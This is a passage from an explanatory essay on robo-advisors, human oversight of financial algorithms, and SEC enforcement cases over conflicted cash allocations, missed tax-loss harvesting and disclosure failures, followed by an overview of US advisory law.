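The 9.6% estimate is hard to believe. For the median client it comes to about $46,000, yet the most visible difference between the advisors is 18 minutes of meetings a year. The same estimates imply that even clients of low-retention advisors valued being in the service as much as an extra return of nearly 5% a year, more than ten times the fee. Inertia is a simpler explanation for why clients stay. In the model, clients reconsider every month, so staying because they never got round to leaving counts as valuing the service.

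The results for newer and long-standing clients also fit the confidence explanation poorly. If advisors mainly make beginners more confident in the service, their effect should fade as clients see its returns for themselves. The paper's introduction reports this pattern, but in its detailed estimates, high-retention advisors reduced quitting after a losing month by more among long-standing clients than among newer ones.

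The firm gains because clients who stay keep paying fees. In the detailed results, this gain is about 0.16% of the client's assets, or roughly $1,200 for the average client over the whole relationship, though the introduction gives 0.26%.

Some advisors keep more clients than others. This finding doesn't depend on the model, and the near-random assignment of clients to advisors makes it convincing. But the clients were 64 years old on average, mostly well off and long familiar with Vanguard, and the years from 2014 to 2018 included no long bear market. Since every client had access to a human advisor, the study can't show how many would have left without one.

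### A banker with the final say

Vanguard's advisors explained a portfolio that the algorithm had chosen. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested a service in which the advisor could overrule the algorithm. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, using seven facts about each loan, such as its size and the borrower's income. It was right about 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 bankers from two branches each assessed ten loans before and after seeing the model's risk rating. They made the final decision on whether to recommend each loan and earned money for correct recommendations.

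The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time, up about 12 percentage points from before they saw its rating. These final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The bankers used their own judgement, but it didn't measurably improve the advice.

That autumn, research assistants recruited 137 customers visiting the branches, and the researchers analysed the decisions of 130. Each customer received €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, first without advice and then with advice. At least one customer in ten would be paid according to the result of one randomly chosen decision.

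The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The first received the model's advice. The second received the bankers' most common final advice and was told that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. The third received the same advice as the second but was told only that it came from a banker.

The model and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans. Customers followed that advice 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed advice by 15.5 percentage points across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. The effect was about 21 points for riskier loans and not clearly different from zero for safer ones.

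Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who heard about both the banker and the AI, so the banker seems to have been enough. If customers had believed that a human and a machine together give better advice than either alone, mentioning the AI should have made them follow it more often.

### What following the advice was worth

The advice was right for seven of the ten loans, whether it came from the model or the bankers, so customers generally gained by following it. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 44.92%.

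This probably exaggerates the gain in euros, because the estimate uses the logarithm of each payoff, which gives near-total losses heavy weight. If a defaulted loan repaid nothing, avoiding such a loss in 8% of decisions would produce the whole effect but save the customer only about €8 per €100 loan on average. The gain came entirely from the riskier loans.

### Why customers trusted the banker

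In the summer of 2024, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. This time everyone received identical advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it 71% of the time when a banker was involved and 65% when it came from an AI alone. After adjustments, the gap was about seven percentage points, roughly half the effect in the branches.

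Participants' beliefs about accuracy didn't explain the gap. They expected a banker working alone to be right less than 70% of the time. The researchers also asked about trust in the advisor's competence, emotional trust, disappointment, control over the decision and shared responsibility. Only emotional trust fitted their explanation. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust among people who felt unsure about their decisions, and people with more emotional trust followed the advice more.

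This is reasonable evidence that the banker's appeal was not mainly about quality, but weaker evidence that emotional trust caused it. Participants reported their trust after making their decisions, and people may say they trust an advisor because they have just followed her advice. Accounting for emotional trust also reduced the estimated effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of it remains unexplained.

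The field experiment was small, and people who visit a bank branch may like bankers more than most people do. Participants also invested the researchers' money, in a single session of about 17 minutes. A client who has lost her own savings on a banker's advice might trust the next recommendation less.

### Checking the machine and making it acceptable

A human in an automated service can check the machine's decisions or make clients more willing to accept them. Legal requirements for human oversight are meant to ensure that decisions are checked, but in both studies the human had a clearer effect on clients' willingness to accept them.

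Checking helps if the human corrects enough bad decisions to make up for the good ones she spoils. On the ten loans shown to customers, the model made three wrong recommendations. The bankers corrected one of them, by recommending a loan that the borrower went on to repay. They also spoiled one of the seven right ones, by advising against another good loan. If a correction gains as much as a new mistake costs, the formula for overrides gives them a value of zero:

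0.3 × 1/3 − 0.7 × 1/7 = 0

Ten loans are far too few to judge bankers in general, but they show that a person can take part in every decision without changing the average result. Human review can also add errors. In an experiment with invented clients, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that professional advisors strongly projected their own portfolios onto the clients, though older and more experienced advisors did so less.

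Reassurance works differently, because its value depends on advice that the human may not have improved at all:

value of reassurance = Δ × [pG − (1 − p)L]

- Δ is how much more often clients follow the advice because a human is involved.
- p is how often the advice is right.
- G is what a client gains by following good advice.
- L is what she loses by following bad advice.

Suppose Δ is 15.5 points, the German estimate, and that good advice gains the customer €10 while bad advice costs her €10. The banker's involvement then gains her an average of 62 cents per decision if the advice is right 70% of the time, but costs her 62 cents if it is right only 30% of the time. Yang and colleagues give a similar warning about unreliable AI. They didn't test bad advice, but customers who respond to the banker's presence and not to the quality of the advice have little protection against bad advice.

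A bank could therefore add a human to a poor algorithm, see more customers follow its advice and conclude that the human had improved the service. To test that conclusion, the bank would need to check the advice from before and after the human's involvement against actual outcomes, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Keeping a client invested through a fall

Helping people accept advice can still be valuable. People often fail to act on good advice when markets fall, as happened with the French alerts, and a calm conversation may prevent an expensive mistake.

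Suppose 70% in shares is right for the teacher, but after a crash she would leave the service and hold cash for two years. On the earlier assumptions, this would cost her about 1.75% a year in certainty equivalent, or 3.5% in total. Human advice in Vanguard's hybrid service costs about 0.15% a year, so it would pay for itself if it prevented one such mistake every 23 years. Most people who invest for a working lifetime will see more than one crash, so the price looks reasonable for anyone prone to panic, but someone who would have stayed calm anyway gets only company for the fee.

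Greig and colleagues measured how many clients left the service, not how many sold their shares, so their results don't show that advisors prevent this mistake. Many who left stayed at Vanguard and managed their own money, and some may have kept much the same portfolio. Even if everyone who left had moved into cash for two years, a high-retention advisor's quit rate, which is lower by about 1.5 percentage points a year, would be worth only about 0.05% a year to the average client.

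An advisor might help more by finding out what the questionnaire missed. If the teacher mentions the flat she plans to buy, the advisor can change her goal before the market falls. But a person isn't always better at drawing out such facts. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that people consider human advisors more competent than AI ones, but that embarrassment can stop them from admitting a mistake to a knowledgeable person. A client with a large credit-card debt may find it easier to type the figure into a form than to tell an advisor.

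Suppose the teacher's portfolio really is too risky for her, and after a crash she tells her advisor that she can't stand the losses. A good advisor would lower her share of equities, but a persuasive one might talk her into leaving it unchanged. A firm that judges advisors by how many clients they keep would count that as a success.

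## When the firm's interest shapes the algorithm

A firm doesn't pay its software a bonus for keeping clients, but it sets the software's target and still wants revenue. A percentage fee on small accounts brings in little, so several firms have looked for other ways to earn money from them, and some of these methods changed what clients held.

### Where a firm can earn more

The firm's interest is most obvious in the list of funds its algorithm buys. In April 2019 SoFi Wealth, a robo-advisor in San Francisco, sold other companies' ETFs in about 20,000 client accounts and put the money into two new ETFs from its own parent company. The SEC (2021) found that SoFi Wealth did this partly to promote the SoFi brand and to give the new funds a large investment on their second day of trading. The sales had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth hadn't considered. It paid a penalty of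 $300,000, or about $15 an account, without admitting or denying the findings. Using a firm's own funds can also benefit clients. Vanguard's hybrid service moved clients almost entirely into Vanguard funds, and their fund costs fell by more than half.

A firm can also earn money from outside companies. When the broker Charles Schwab launched a robo-advisor with no advisory fee in 2015, InvestmentNews' *Schwab 'robo-adviser' bets big on cash and 'smart' beta* listed three sources of income: clients' cash, payments from outside fund managers, and payment for order flow. In payment for order flow, a trading firm pays a broker to send it clients' orders, and the clients may get slightly worse prices as a result. This hardly matters to most clients of robo-advisors, because the software trades so little. If the teacher got a price 0.05% worse on both halves of her $420 rebalancing trade, she would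 lose 42 cents. Someone who traded every day would lose far more.

Default settings matter more because many people accept whatever the firm suggests first. Ally Invest, which belongs to the same group as the online bank Ally, offered a robo-advisor account that held 30% of the client's money in cash. This account was the default recommendation for new clients from September 2019 to September 2022, according to American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions*.

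A cheap portfolio can bring in customers for loans, bank accounts and human advice. This gives the firm a reason to hold on to a client's money even when she should withdraw it to pay off a credit card.

### Schwab's free portfolios

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios placed a preset share of each client's money in cash, from 6% to 29.4% depending on the model portfolio. The cash went to Schwab's own bank, which lent it out for more interest than it paid the clients and kept the difference.

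Clients could see the cash in their accounts, but Schwab gave them a misleading reason for it. Its disclosures described a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" in pursuit of optimal returns. The SEC found that Schwab had set the cash level in advance so that its bank would earn at least a minimum amount, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported from the order. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said the real basis was "how much money the company wanted to make".

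Schwab knew from its own data that under most market conditions the cash would earn its clients less money for the same amount of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Some of its advertisements implied that clients would end up richer because they paid no advisory fee. But its internal models showed that when assets such as shares did better than cash, the cash would reduce returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have.

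The SEC's case covered March 2015 to November 2018. In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to the clients who had lost out, including about $52 million in gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. Michael Kitces, a commentator on financial advice, noted that a robo-advisor charging 0.25% would need about $75 billion under management to earn $187 million in a year.

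Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) defends the service as a fair exchange in which clients may choose to pay no advisory fee and Schwab, in return, holds some of their money in cash. The company denies hiding that it earns revenue and says it addressed the SEC's concerns years earlier. At the launch, it also justified the cash on investment grounds, saying that cautious investors need something safe and that its research had found cash less volatile than short-term bonds or gold.

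Somebody has to pay for the service, and many portfolios should include some cash. But neither fact is a reason to think that the right amount of cash for a client is the amount that guaranteed the bank a minimum income.

Lauren Barbiero and two other clients sued Schwab in September 2021. They said that unwarranted cash holdings had cost investors as much as $500 million in market gains, according to InvestmentNews' *Judge tosses class-action complaint against Schwab robo-adviser* (2022). Their complaint, *Barbiero et al v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc*, quotes Schwab's website: "Some cash alternatives outside of the program pay a higher yield." Schwab had therefore disclosed the cash and its poor return, but not why it held so much.

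A district judge dismissed the case in June 2022, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal a year later in *Lauren Barbiero v. Charles Schwab Investment Advisory, Inc* (2023). The appeals court based its ruling on a 1998 federal law that bars most large class actions that use state law to allege deception in securities trading, and didn't decide whether the portfolios held too much cash. The clients argued that their complaint was about cash, which isn't a security. The judges answered that if an account held too much cash, it must have held too few securities, so the federal law applied.

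The clients also argued that Schwab had done the trading, not them. The judges said this made no difference, because the complaint showed that the clients had control over Schwab's trades. Few people who hand their savings to a discretionary manager would say they control its trades. The 1998 law doesn't stop a client from suing alone, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over what one account loses.

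### What 15% in cash costs

A simple formula gives the return that a client loses each year:

yearly cost = share in cash × (return on the assets it displaces − interest on the cash)

If a portfolio holds 15% in cash, and the cash earns four percentage points less than the assets it replaces, the cost is 0.15 × 4, or 0.6% a year. On the teacher's $10,000 that is $60 in the first year, compared with $25 for an advisory fee of 0.25%. If her portfolio would otherwise earn 6% a year, the fee would reduce her balance after 30 years by about $4,000, and the cash would reduce it by about $9,000.

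With the same four-point gap, Schwab's lowest cash share, 6%, would cost investors 0.24% a year, almost the same as the usual fee. Its highest, 29.4%, would cost them nearly 1.2%, more than a traditional advisor typically charges.

The client can see a fee on her statement, but not the cost of holding cash, because that cost is money she never earned. That cost also varies from year to year, and when shares and bonds both fall, holding cash helps her.

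But 0.6% can overstate the harm, because holding cash may also reduce the teacher's risk. Suppose 70% in shares is right for her, and moving 15% of each holding into cash leaves her with 59.5% in shares. If the cash pays as much as her bonds, her expected return drops by about half a percentage point. But she also bears less risk, so on the earlier assumptions about shares, her certainty equivalent drops by only about 0.04%, or $4 a year.

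She gets no such compensation if the cash pays less than other investments that are just as safe. Each percentage point of that shortfall costs her 0.15% a year, so the interest rate on the cash can matter more to her than the amount of cash. The SEC's finding that Schwab's clients earned less for the same risk suggests that at least part of their loss came from this kind of shortfall.

Schwab has since raised the interest it pays on the cash. According to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program*, the cash earned 3.21% from June 2026, and the bank resets the rate every month to match the yield on one of Schwab's government money market funds. Clients still have to hold the cash, and the bank still earns income on it, but most of the shortfall should be gone as long as the bank keeps setting the rate this way.

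### Ally and the limits of disclosure

Ally's account with 30% in cash also had no advisory fee. An outside broker deposited clients' cash at several banks, including Ally's, and paid part of the interest to Ally's brokerage. In March 2026 the SEC found that Ally Invest had chosen the 30% partly to make up for the missing fee and hadn't told clients. Ally Invest had also told clients that it managed these accounts by modern portfolio theory, which grew out of Markowitz's work, but it had applied the theory only to the other 70%.

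Ally Invest settled for $500,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC made no finding that clients had lost money, and it ordered no compensation, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon's analysis, *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*. Ally Invest managed about $1.4 billion for roughly 80,000 clients. If half of that was in these accounts, they held about $210 million in cash, and every percentage point that Ally's companies earned on it was worth $2.1 million a year, more than four times the penalty.

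Ally Invest now discloses in its brochure that it has "an incentive to set the cash buffer percentage higher than it otherwise would", as InvestmentNews' *SEC hits robo-advisor Ally Invest with $500K fine over cash allocation conflict* (2026) reports. The accounts still hold about 30% in cash. A client who reads the brochure learns that this percentage may be too high, but not what it would be without the incentive. The disclosure is useful because she can choose to avoid the account, but it doesn't let her correct the percentage.

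Disclosure is still the main remedy in these cases, and the SEC has withdrawn a proposal that would have gone further on conflicts in predictive software. It has also closed some of its investigations into how firms handle clients' cash, according to public filings mentioned by the law firm Bressler (2026). Cash remains lucrative for brokers, though Shaw (2026), in *RIAs working with Schwab get higher-yielding option for clients' cash*, describes AI as a threat to that business. An AI tool that moved idle money to the best available rate would cut into brokers' profits.

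### Software that did less than clients were told

At Schwab and Ally, the software did what the firm intended. In the SEC's cases against Wealthfront and Betterment, the software did less than the firm had told clients it would.

Both cases concerned tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment at a loss to reduce a tax bill. Suppose the teacher's account is taxable and a fund she bought for $3,000 is now worth $2,500. The software sells it and buys a similar fund, so she stays invested and has a $500 loss that can offset gains elsewhere. But if she buys the same or a nearly identical fund within 30 days, the sale counts as a wash sale and she can't use the loss that year.

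From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that nobody had programmed the software to do this. Rebalancing, for example, could trigger a wash sale. At least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the service had wash sales, but these came to only about 2.3% of the losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, so most clients probably lost little. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered questionable marketing, including about $97,000 in payments to bloggers for referring new clients.

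Betterment's failures were more varied. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) identified three:

- Its software originally scanned accounts for losses every trading day. In January 2016 heavy trading volume led Betterment to scan each account every other day instead, but some of its marketing promised daily scans until 2019. About 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.
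- Clients who combined a Betterment portfolio with one from another manager had fewer losses harvested, because the software avoided trades that might cause wash sales between the two. The restriction was sensible, but Betterment didn't explain it. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million.
- Two coding errors switched off tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. At least 700 of them lost about $1.1 million in total.

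The coding errors hurt far fewer people than the change in scanning but cost them much more, about $1,600 per affected account compared with $76. Each error lasted more than two and a half years, and most clients had little chance of noticing. Betterment found one after a client asked about it and the other after an outside advisor did.

Betterment's own interest is easier to see in how it handled these problems than in the problems themselves, which don't look like a plan to take money from clients. It credited about $9,000 to the clients of the advisor who had asked about harvesting, but didn't compensate other clients with the same problem. When it emailed clients about a coding error that had lasted nearly three years, it mentioned only 2018. It also added a disclaimer about missed harvests to its contract without notifying existing clients. A firm that discovers its own mistake can decide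 whom to tell and how much to pay, unless a regulator steps in. The SEC did so in 2023, and Betterment agreed to a $9 million penalty for distribution to affected clients, without admitting or denying the findings.

Some firms have exaggerated what their software does. The SEC settled with two investment advisers over false or misleading statements about their use of AI, as The 40 Act Blog's *SEC Settles Charges with Advisers for Marketing Rule Violations* describes. Clients can't easily check such claims, because a portfolio looks the same whether an AI model or an employee chose it.

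### Are human advisors any better?

Human advisors have conflicts of interest too. From August 2020 to December 2023, Vanguard used bonuses, pay rises and sometimes promotions to encourage advisors to enrol clients in its hybrid service and keep them there, while some of its documents said the advisors received no additional compensation. The SEC (2025) fined Vanguard's advisory arm $19.5 million, which it paid without admitting or denying the findings. On the same day, the retirement company Empower agreed to pay just under $6 million in a similar case, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Fines Vanguard, Empower*. Charles Schwab tells clients that its representatives earn more for recommending some services than others.

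Penalties are a poor measure of what such conflicts cost clients. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that conflicted advice lowered retirement savers' returns by about one percentage point a year. The industry disputed the estimate, which relied heavily on studies of funds that brokers sold for commission. If it is even roughly right, the cost is of the same order as that of keeping 15% of a portfolio in cash that earns little interest.

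But conflicts of interest don't explain all bad human advice. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero examined the personal accounts of Canadian advisors. The advisors bought expensive funds and chased past returns with their own money, much as they did with their clients'. Removing their commissions wouldn't change their advice if they sincerely believed in expensive funds.

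The conflicts also spread differently through software than through human advisors. A thousand advisors with the same bonus scheme will respond in different ways, and some will ignore it. SoFi Wealth changed about 20,000 accounts in a single day with one decision, and no employee had to recommend the new funds to a client in person. A firm can correct software just as quickly, whereas advisors may keep their old habits after the firm changes their bonuses.

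Software is also easier to inspect than human advice. An investigator can run it with different inputs, as Scherer and Lehner did from the outside, and measure its effect on each account. The SEC could calculate a dollar amount for Betterment's missed harvests, but nobody can replay thousands of conversations between advisors and clients to see how a different bonus would have changed the advice.

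This advantage depends on what records the firm has kept. Betterment couldn't tell investigators which clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017, because it hadn't kept accurate records. Code also doesn't record motives. A line that puts 15% in cash looks the same whether the firm was thinking of the client's safety or its bank's profits, and the SEC also relied on internal analyses for its account of Schwab's motives. A bias towards certain shares would be harder still to find in a language model, because no single line of code would contain it.

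Even when the evidence exists, regulators can take years to act on it:

| Firm | What it failed to tell clients | Conduct began | SEC order | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront | Its software didn't check for all wash sales | 2012 | 2018 | $250,000 |
| Schwab | It set the cash share to earn its bank a minimum income | 2015 | 2022 | $187 million |
| Betterment | Its software looked for losses less often than advertised | 2016 | 2023 | $9 million |
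| SoFi Wealth | It preferred its parent company's funds | 2019 | 2021 | $300,000 |
| Ally Invest | It chose the cash share partly to replace a fee | 2019 | 2026 | $500,000 |
| Vanguard (human advisors) | Its advisors gained by enrolling clients | 2020 | 2025 | $19.5 million |

The five robo-advisor cases took between two and seven years from the start of the conduct to the order, and the Vanguard case took five. In this small sample, software doesn't seem to have sped up enforcement.

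### Why an override offers little protection

Being able to override a biased algorithm does little for the client when the bias is a permanent excess of cash. The excess makes the algorithm's choice slightly wrong for her all the time, so q, the frequency of wrong choices in the earlier formula for the value of overrides, is high. But h, how often she overrides a wrong choice, is close to zero because she can't see that anything is wrong. G, what she gains when she does override, is also close to zero because the firm controls the alternatives. Every Schwab model portfolio held at least 6% in cash, and Schwab still calls the cash programme a required feature. A client who objected could switch to another portfolio with cash in it, or leave.

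She couldn't rely on seeing the cost in her returns either. A cost of 0.6% a year is about 0.05% a month, while a portfolio with 70% in shares commonly gains or loses 3% in a month. Suppose she tracked an otherwise identical portfolio without the cash, which no ordinary client does. The gap between the two would average 0.6% a year but vary by about 1.7 percentage points from year to year, which is 15% of the portfolio's own volatility. She would need about 31 years of results to be reasonably confident that the gap wasn't luck.

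Requiring her approval for each trade wouldn't help much, because the bias is in the target allocation. Each trade would look sensible, so she would approve it and still hold the 15% in cash. A human advisor might explain the cash to her, but one who works for the same firm may well repeat the explanation in its brochure.

Comparing firms would be more useful, since a rival has no reason to protect Schwab's bank, but recommendations vary so much that an extra 15% in cash wouldn't look strange. Firms advised Morningstar's hypothetical investor, who had seven years to save, to hold anywhere from 44% to 91% in shares. The clearest evidence against Schwab was in its internal analyses, which the SEC could obtain but the teacher could not.

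## What the law requires of automated advice and automated management

The teacher can't read a firm's internal analyses or test its code, so she depends on regulators and courts to hold the firm to its duties. Those duties depend on how she gets a portfolio, even if the portfolio is the same.

### One portfolio, four sets of duties

Suppose the teacher ends up with 70% in shares and 30% in bonds. Under US law, she could have reached that mix in four main ways.

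She might read on a website that many people her age hold this mix. The publisher tells every reader the same thing and owes her little more than honesty. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters don't have to register as investment advisers. If the website belongs to a broker, a firm that executes customers' trades, the broker must also keep its marketing fair and balanced. But neither the publisher nor the broker has to ask about her circumstances, and neither has broken a rule if 70% is far too much for her.

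A broker might instead ask her questions in its app and recommend the mix to her personally. Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since June 2020, requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in her best interest. The broker can't put its own interest ahead of hers, and it must disclose its conflicts and have policies for dealing with them. These duties apply when it makes the recommendation, so if her shares later drift to 74%, or she loses her job, the broker doesn't have to act unless it has agreed to monitor her account.

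A firm that charges for advice about securities, which the law calls an investment adviser, might recommend a mix of investments and leave the client to buy it. The adviser owes the client a fiduciary duty, and the service they agree on determines how long it must monitor the investments. A client who pays every year can usually expect continued monitoring, but one who pays once for a plan can't expect much after receiving it.

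If an adviser manages an account at its discretion, its duty covers every trade the software makes or misses for as long as the adviser has permission to trade. Since 2019, the SEC has taken the position that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account should generally register as an investment adviser, because managing the account is then more than incidental to executing trades.

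| How the portfolio reaches her | What the firm owes her | Continued monitoring | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Honesty, and fair marketing if the firm is a broker | No | Brokers keep marketing material, usually for three years |
| Broker's recommendation | Her best interest at the time of the recommendation | Only if the broker has agreed to it | What the broker asked and told her, for at least six years |
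| Adviser's recommendation | Fiduciary duty within the agreed service | As far as the agreed service requires | Written advice and agreements, usually for five years |
| Discretionary management | Fiduciary duty for the whole account | Yes, for as long as the firm manages it | The same, plus which trades the firm made at its discretion |

The differences matter most when the client does nothing. Clients of advice-only services often ignore good recommendations, and a firm that gave the right advice generally hasn't failed in its duty if the client never acts on it. A firm with discretionary management of the same account could breach its duty by leaving it untouched for years.

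### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

Suitability is the least demanding of the three standards. Suppose two funds track the same share index, but one costs 0.03% a year and the other 0.5%. If the index suits the teacher, both funds may be suitable. A broker or adviser that must act in her best interest needs a good reason to choose the more expensive one, which would cost her about $33 more a year on $7,000. It must consider cost, though it doesn't always have to choose the cheapest product.

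Fiduciary duty also demands best interest, but it covers the whole relationship and not just single recommendations. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 mainly prohibits fraud. In 1963 the Supreme Court read it as recognising that advisers are fiduciaries, and the SEC divides their duty into two parts:

- The duty of care requires the adviser to learn enough about the client to give advice in her best interest, to seek good terms for her trades, and to monitor her account as far as the service requires.
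- The duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests first. It must disclose its conflicts fully enough for her to give informed consent, or else remove them.

An adviser can narrow the service by agreement, for example by managing only one account, but it can't make the client sign away the duty altogether.

In February 2017 the SEC (2017) confirmed that robo-advisors have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers, and its staff published guidance on how to meet them. Dechert's *SEC Staff Issues Guidance Update and Investor Bulletin on “Robo-Advisers”* (2017) describes the guidance in detail. The guidance also covers digital portfolio tools at traditional firms, and it deals with three subjects.

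The staff suggested that firms disclose what the algorithm does, what assumptions it uses, and when employees might override it, for instance by halting trading in a crisis. They also suggested that firms disclose outside companies' interests in the software. In the staff's example, a company supplies an algorithm at a discount, and the algorithm steers clients into products that earn the company a fee.

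On suitability, the staff worried about questionnaires that gave clients no room to add context, and about firms that didn't follow up on inconsistent answers. A pop-up box could point out an inconsistency. Such a prompt might have helped the teacher whose questionnaire recorded half her true risk aversion, if another of her answers had contradicted that result.

On compliance, the staff wanted firms to test their code before using it and periodically afterwards, and to tell clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

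The staff's advice to firms didn't make any particular practice compulsory. Dechert objected that the staff had never defined an "algorithm" or explained why automated advice raises different problems from human advice. It also worried that robo-advisors could face stricter liability just because software leaves an audit trail that human judgement doesn't. But that trail also helps clients recover their losses, as it did in the Betterment case.

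### What examiners found

By 2021 SEC examiners had inspected a range of firms that offered automated advice, and nearly all received a deficiency letter, which lists problems to correct. According to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), many firms had never tested whether their platform's advice matched clients' objectives. Some client questionnaires collected only a few facts. More than half of the firms had contracts that limited their liability in ways that might conflict with their fiduciary duty.

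The result shows that many firms were trading clients' savings with software they hadn't checked properly. It doesn't show that robo-advisors are worse than traditional advisers, because deficiency letters are also common among traditional advisers and the examiners didn't compare the two groups. Other robo-advisors tested their algorithms at least quarterly, restricted who could change the code and warned their compliance staff before major changes. The examiners didn't criticise portfolio management or record-keeping at firms with effective compliance programmes.

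The examiners also looked at a problem specific to discretionary management. If a firm manages thousands of accounts in much the same way, they start to resemble a mutual fund, which has to register as an investment company. Rule 3a-4, which the SEC adopted in 1997, lets firms avoid registration if they treat clients individually. Among other things, a client must be able to impose reasonable restrictions, such as a ban on tobacco shares, and keep the rights of an owner. The firm must also invite her every quarter to report changes in her circumstances, and give her access to staff who know about her account.

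The examiners reviewed such programmes at more than two dozen firms. Many firms didn't realise that their programme might count as an unregistered investment company. Some that relied on the rule made clients switch to a different portfolio if they wanted a restriction, or warned them of unspecified "negative consequences". Others offered only technical support where the rule required someone who knew the account.

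Dechert complains that regulators treat the strengths of automated services, such as consistency, as failures to tailor the service to each client. The complaint is partly fair, since two clients with the same needs should get the same portfolio. But a firm that asks only a few questions can't tell whether their needs are the same.

### Internet advisers

In the United States, small advisers generally register with states and larger ones with the SEC. White & Case's *SEC Modernizes Internet Adviser Rule* gives the basic threshold in the Investment Advisers Act as $25 million under management. A new robo-advisor could easily have clients in 40 states before it reached that size, so since 2002 a rule has let firms that advise through an interactive website register with the SEC immediately.

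The old rule let a firm advise up to 14 clients a year by means other than an interactive website. Nearly half of the firms that relied on the rule in the 2021 examinations didn't qualify, in some cases because they had no interactive website. The SEC (2024) tightened the rule in March 2024. Firms that rely on it must now have a working website that serves more than one client, and must advise every client only through that website. They had until the end of March 2025 to comply.

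K&L Gates' *The SEC Limits the Internet Adviser Exemption* (2024) points out that advice a person tailors to a client doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if the firm delivers it electronically. A small start-up that relies on the exemption therefore can't have an employee give personal advice to a client frightened by a market crash, although most established robo-advisors now offer some human help. The restriction makes sense as a definition of an internet business, but it discourages the smallest firms from adding a person where one might be useful.

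### What counts as a recommendation

A broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest begins only when the broker makes a recommendation. US regulators have no precise definition of "recommendation". They ask whether a reasonable person would see a message as a "call to action", and whether it would be likely to influence someone to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

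The brokerage Robinhood (2023) set out this test in a letter to the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators. Research pages, search tools and news alerts that a customer has asked for generally aren't recommendations. But Robinhood accepts that it makes recommendations when it suggests a customer's first trade or a portfolio for a retirement account, because an algorithm chooses the investments based on the customer's answers.

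The state regulators had proposed a much wider definition that would have covered "any means, method or mechanism to feature or promote" an account type, security or strategy. Robinhood replied that this would turn mass emails and even subway posters into personal recommendations. Brokers would then have to either assess every customer before showing her anything or show her less.

Robinhood is probably right about the posters. But in its letter it also explains that brokers like it deliberately design their services to avoid making recommendations, which saves them the cost of complying with the rules and helps keep prices low. The existing test deals poorly with apps that encourage trading without telling anyone what to buy. Robinhood called it offensive and unsupported to suggest that brokers use such designs to prey on customers. A month later it agreed to pay $7.5 million to settle a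 case in which Massachusetts had accused it of, among other things, using game-like features to encourage inexperienced customers to trade.

### The proposal to neutralise conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that would have dealt with some of these designs and with biased portfolios. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the rule aimed to stop brokers and investment advisers from using predictive technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investor's expense.

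Suppose an algorithm ranks funds by this formula:

score = client's expected return + λ × firm's revenue

λ is the weight that the firm puts on its own income. Fund A returns 5% a year to the client and pays the firm nothing. Fund B returns 4.9% and pays the firm 0.3%. If λ is zero, the algorithm picks A. If λ is 0.5, B scores 5.05 and wins, and a client with $10,000 loses $10 a year.

Under existing law, an investment adviser can often keep a conflict like this if it discloses the conflict clearly and the client consents. Under the proposal, disclosure alone would no longer have been enough. The firm would have had to look for the conflict, decide whether it put the firm's interest ahead of the client's, remove or neutralise it if it did, and keep records of these checks. The client wouldn't have had to guess what the algorithm would have picked without the conflict.

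Critics mainly objected that the proposal covered far too much. Its definition of the technology included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment behaviour, according to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*. Critics pointed out that this could include an ordinary spreadsheet. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Many firms also argued that existing duties covered conflicts regardless of the technology, and that the proposal's cost would discourage them from offering useful tools.

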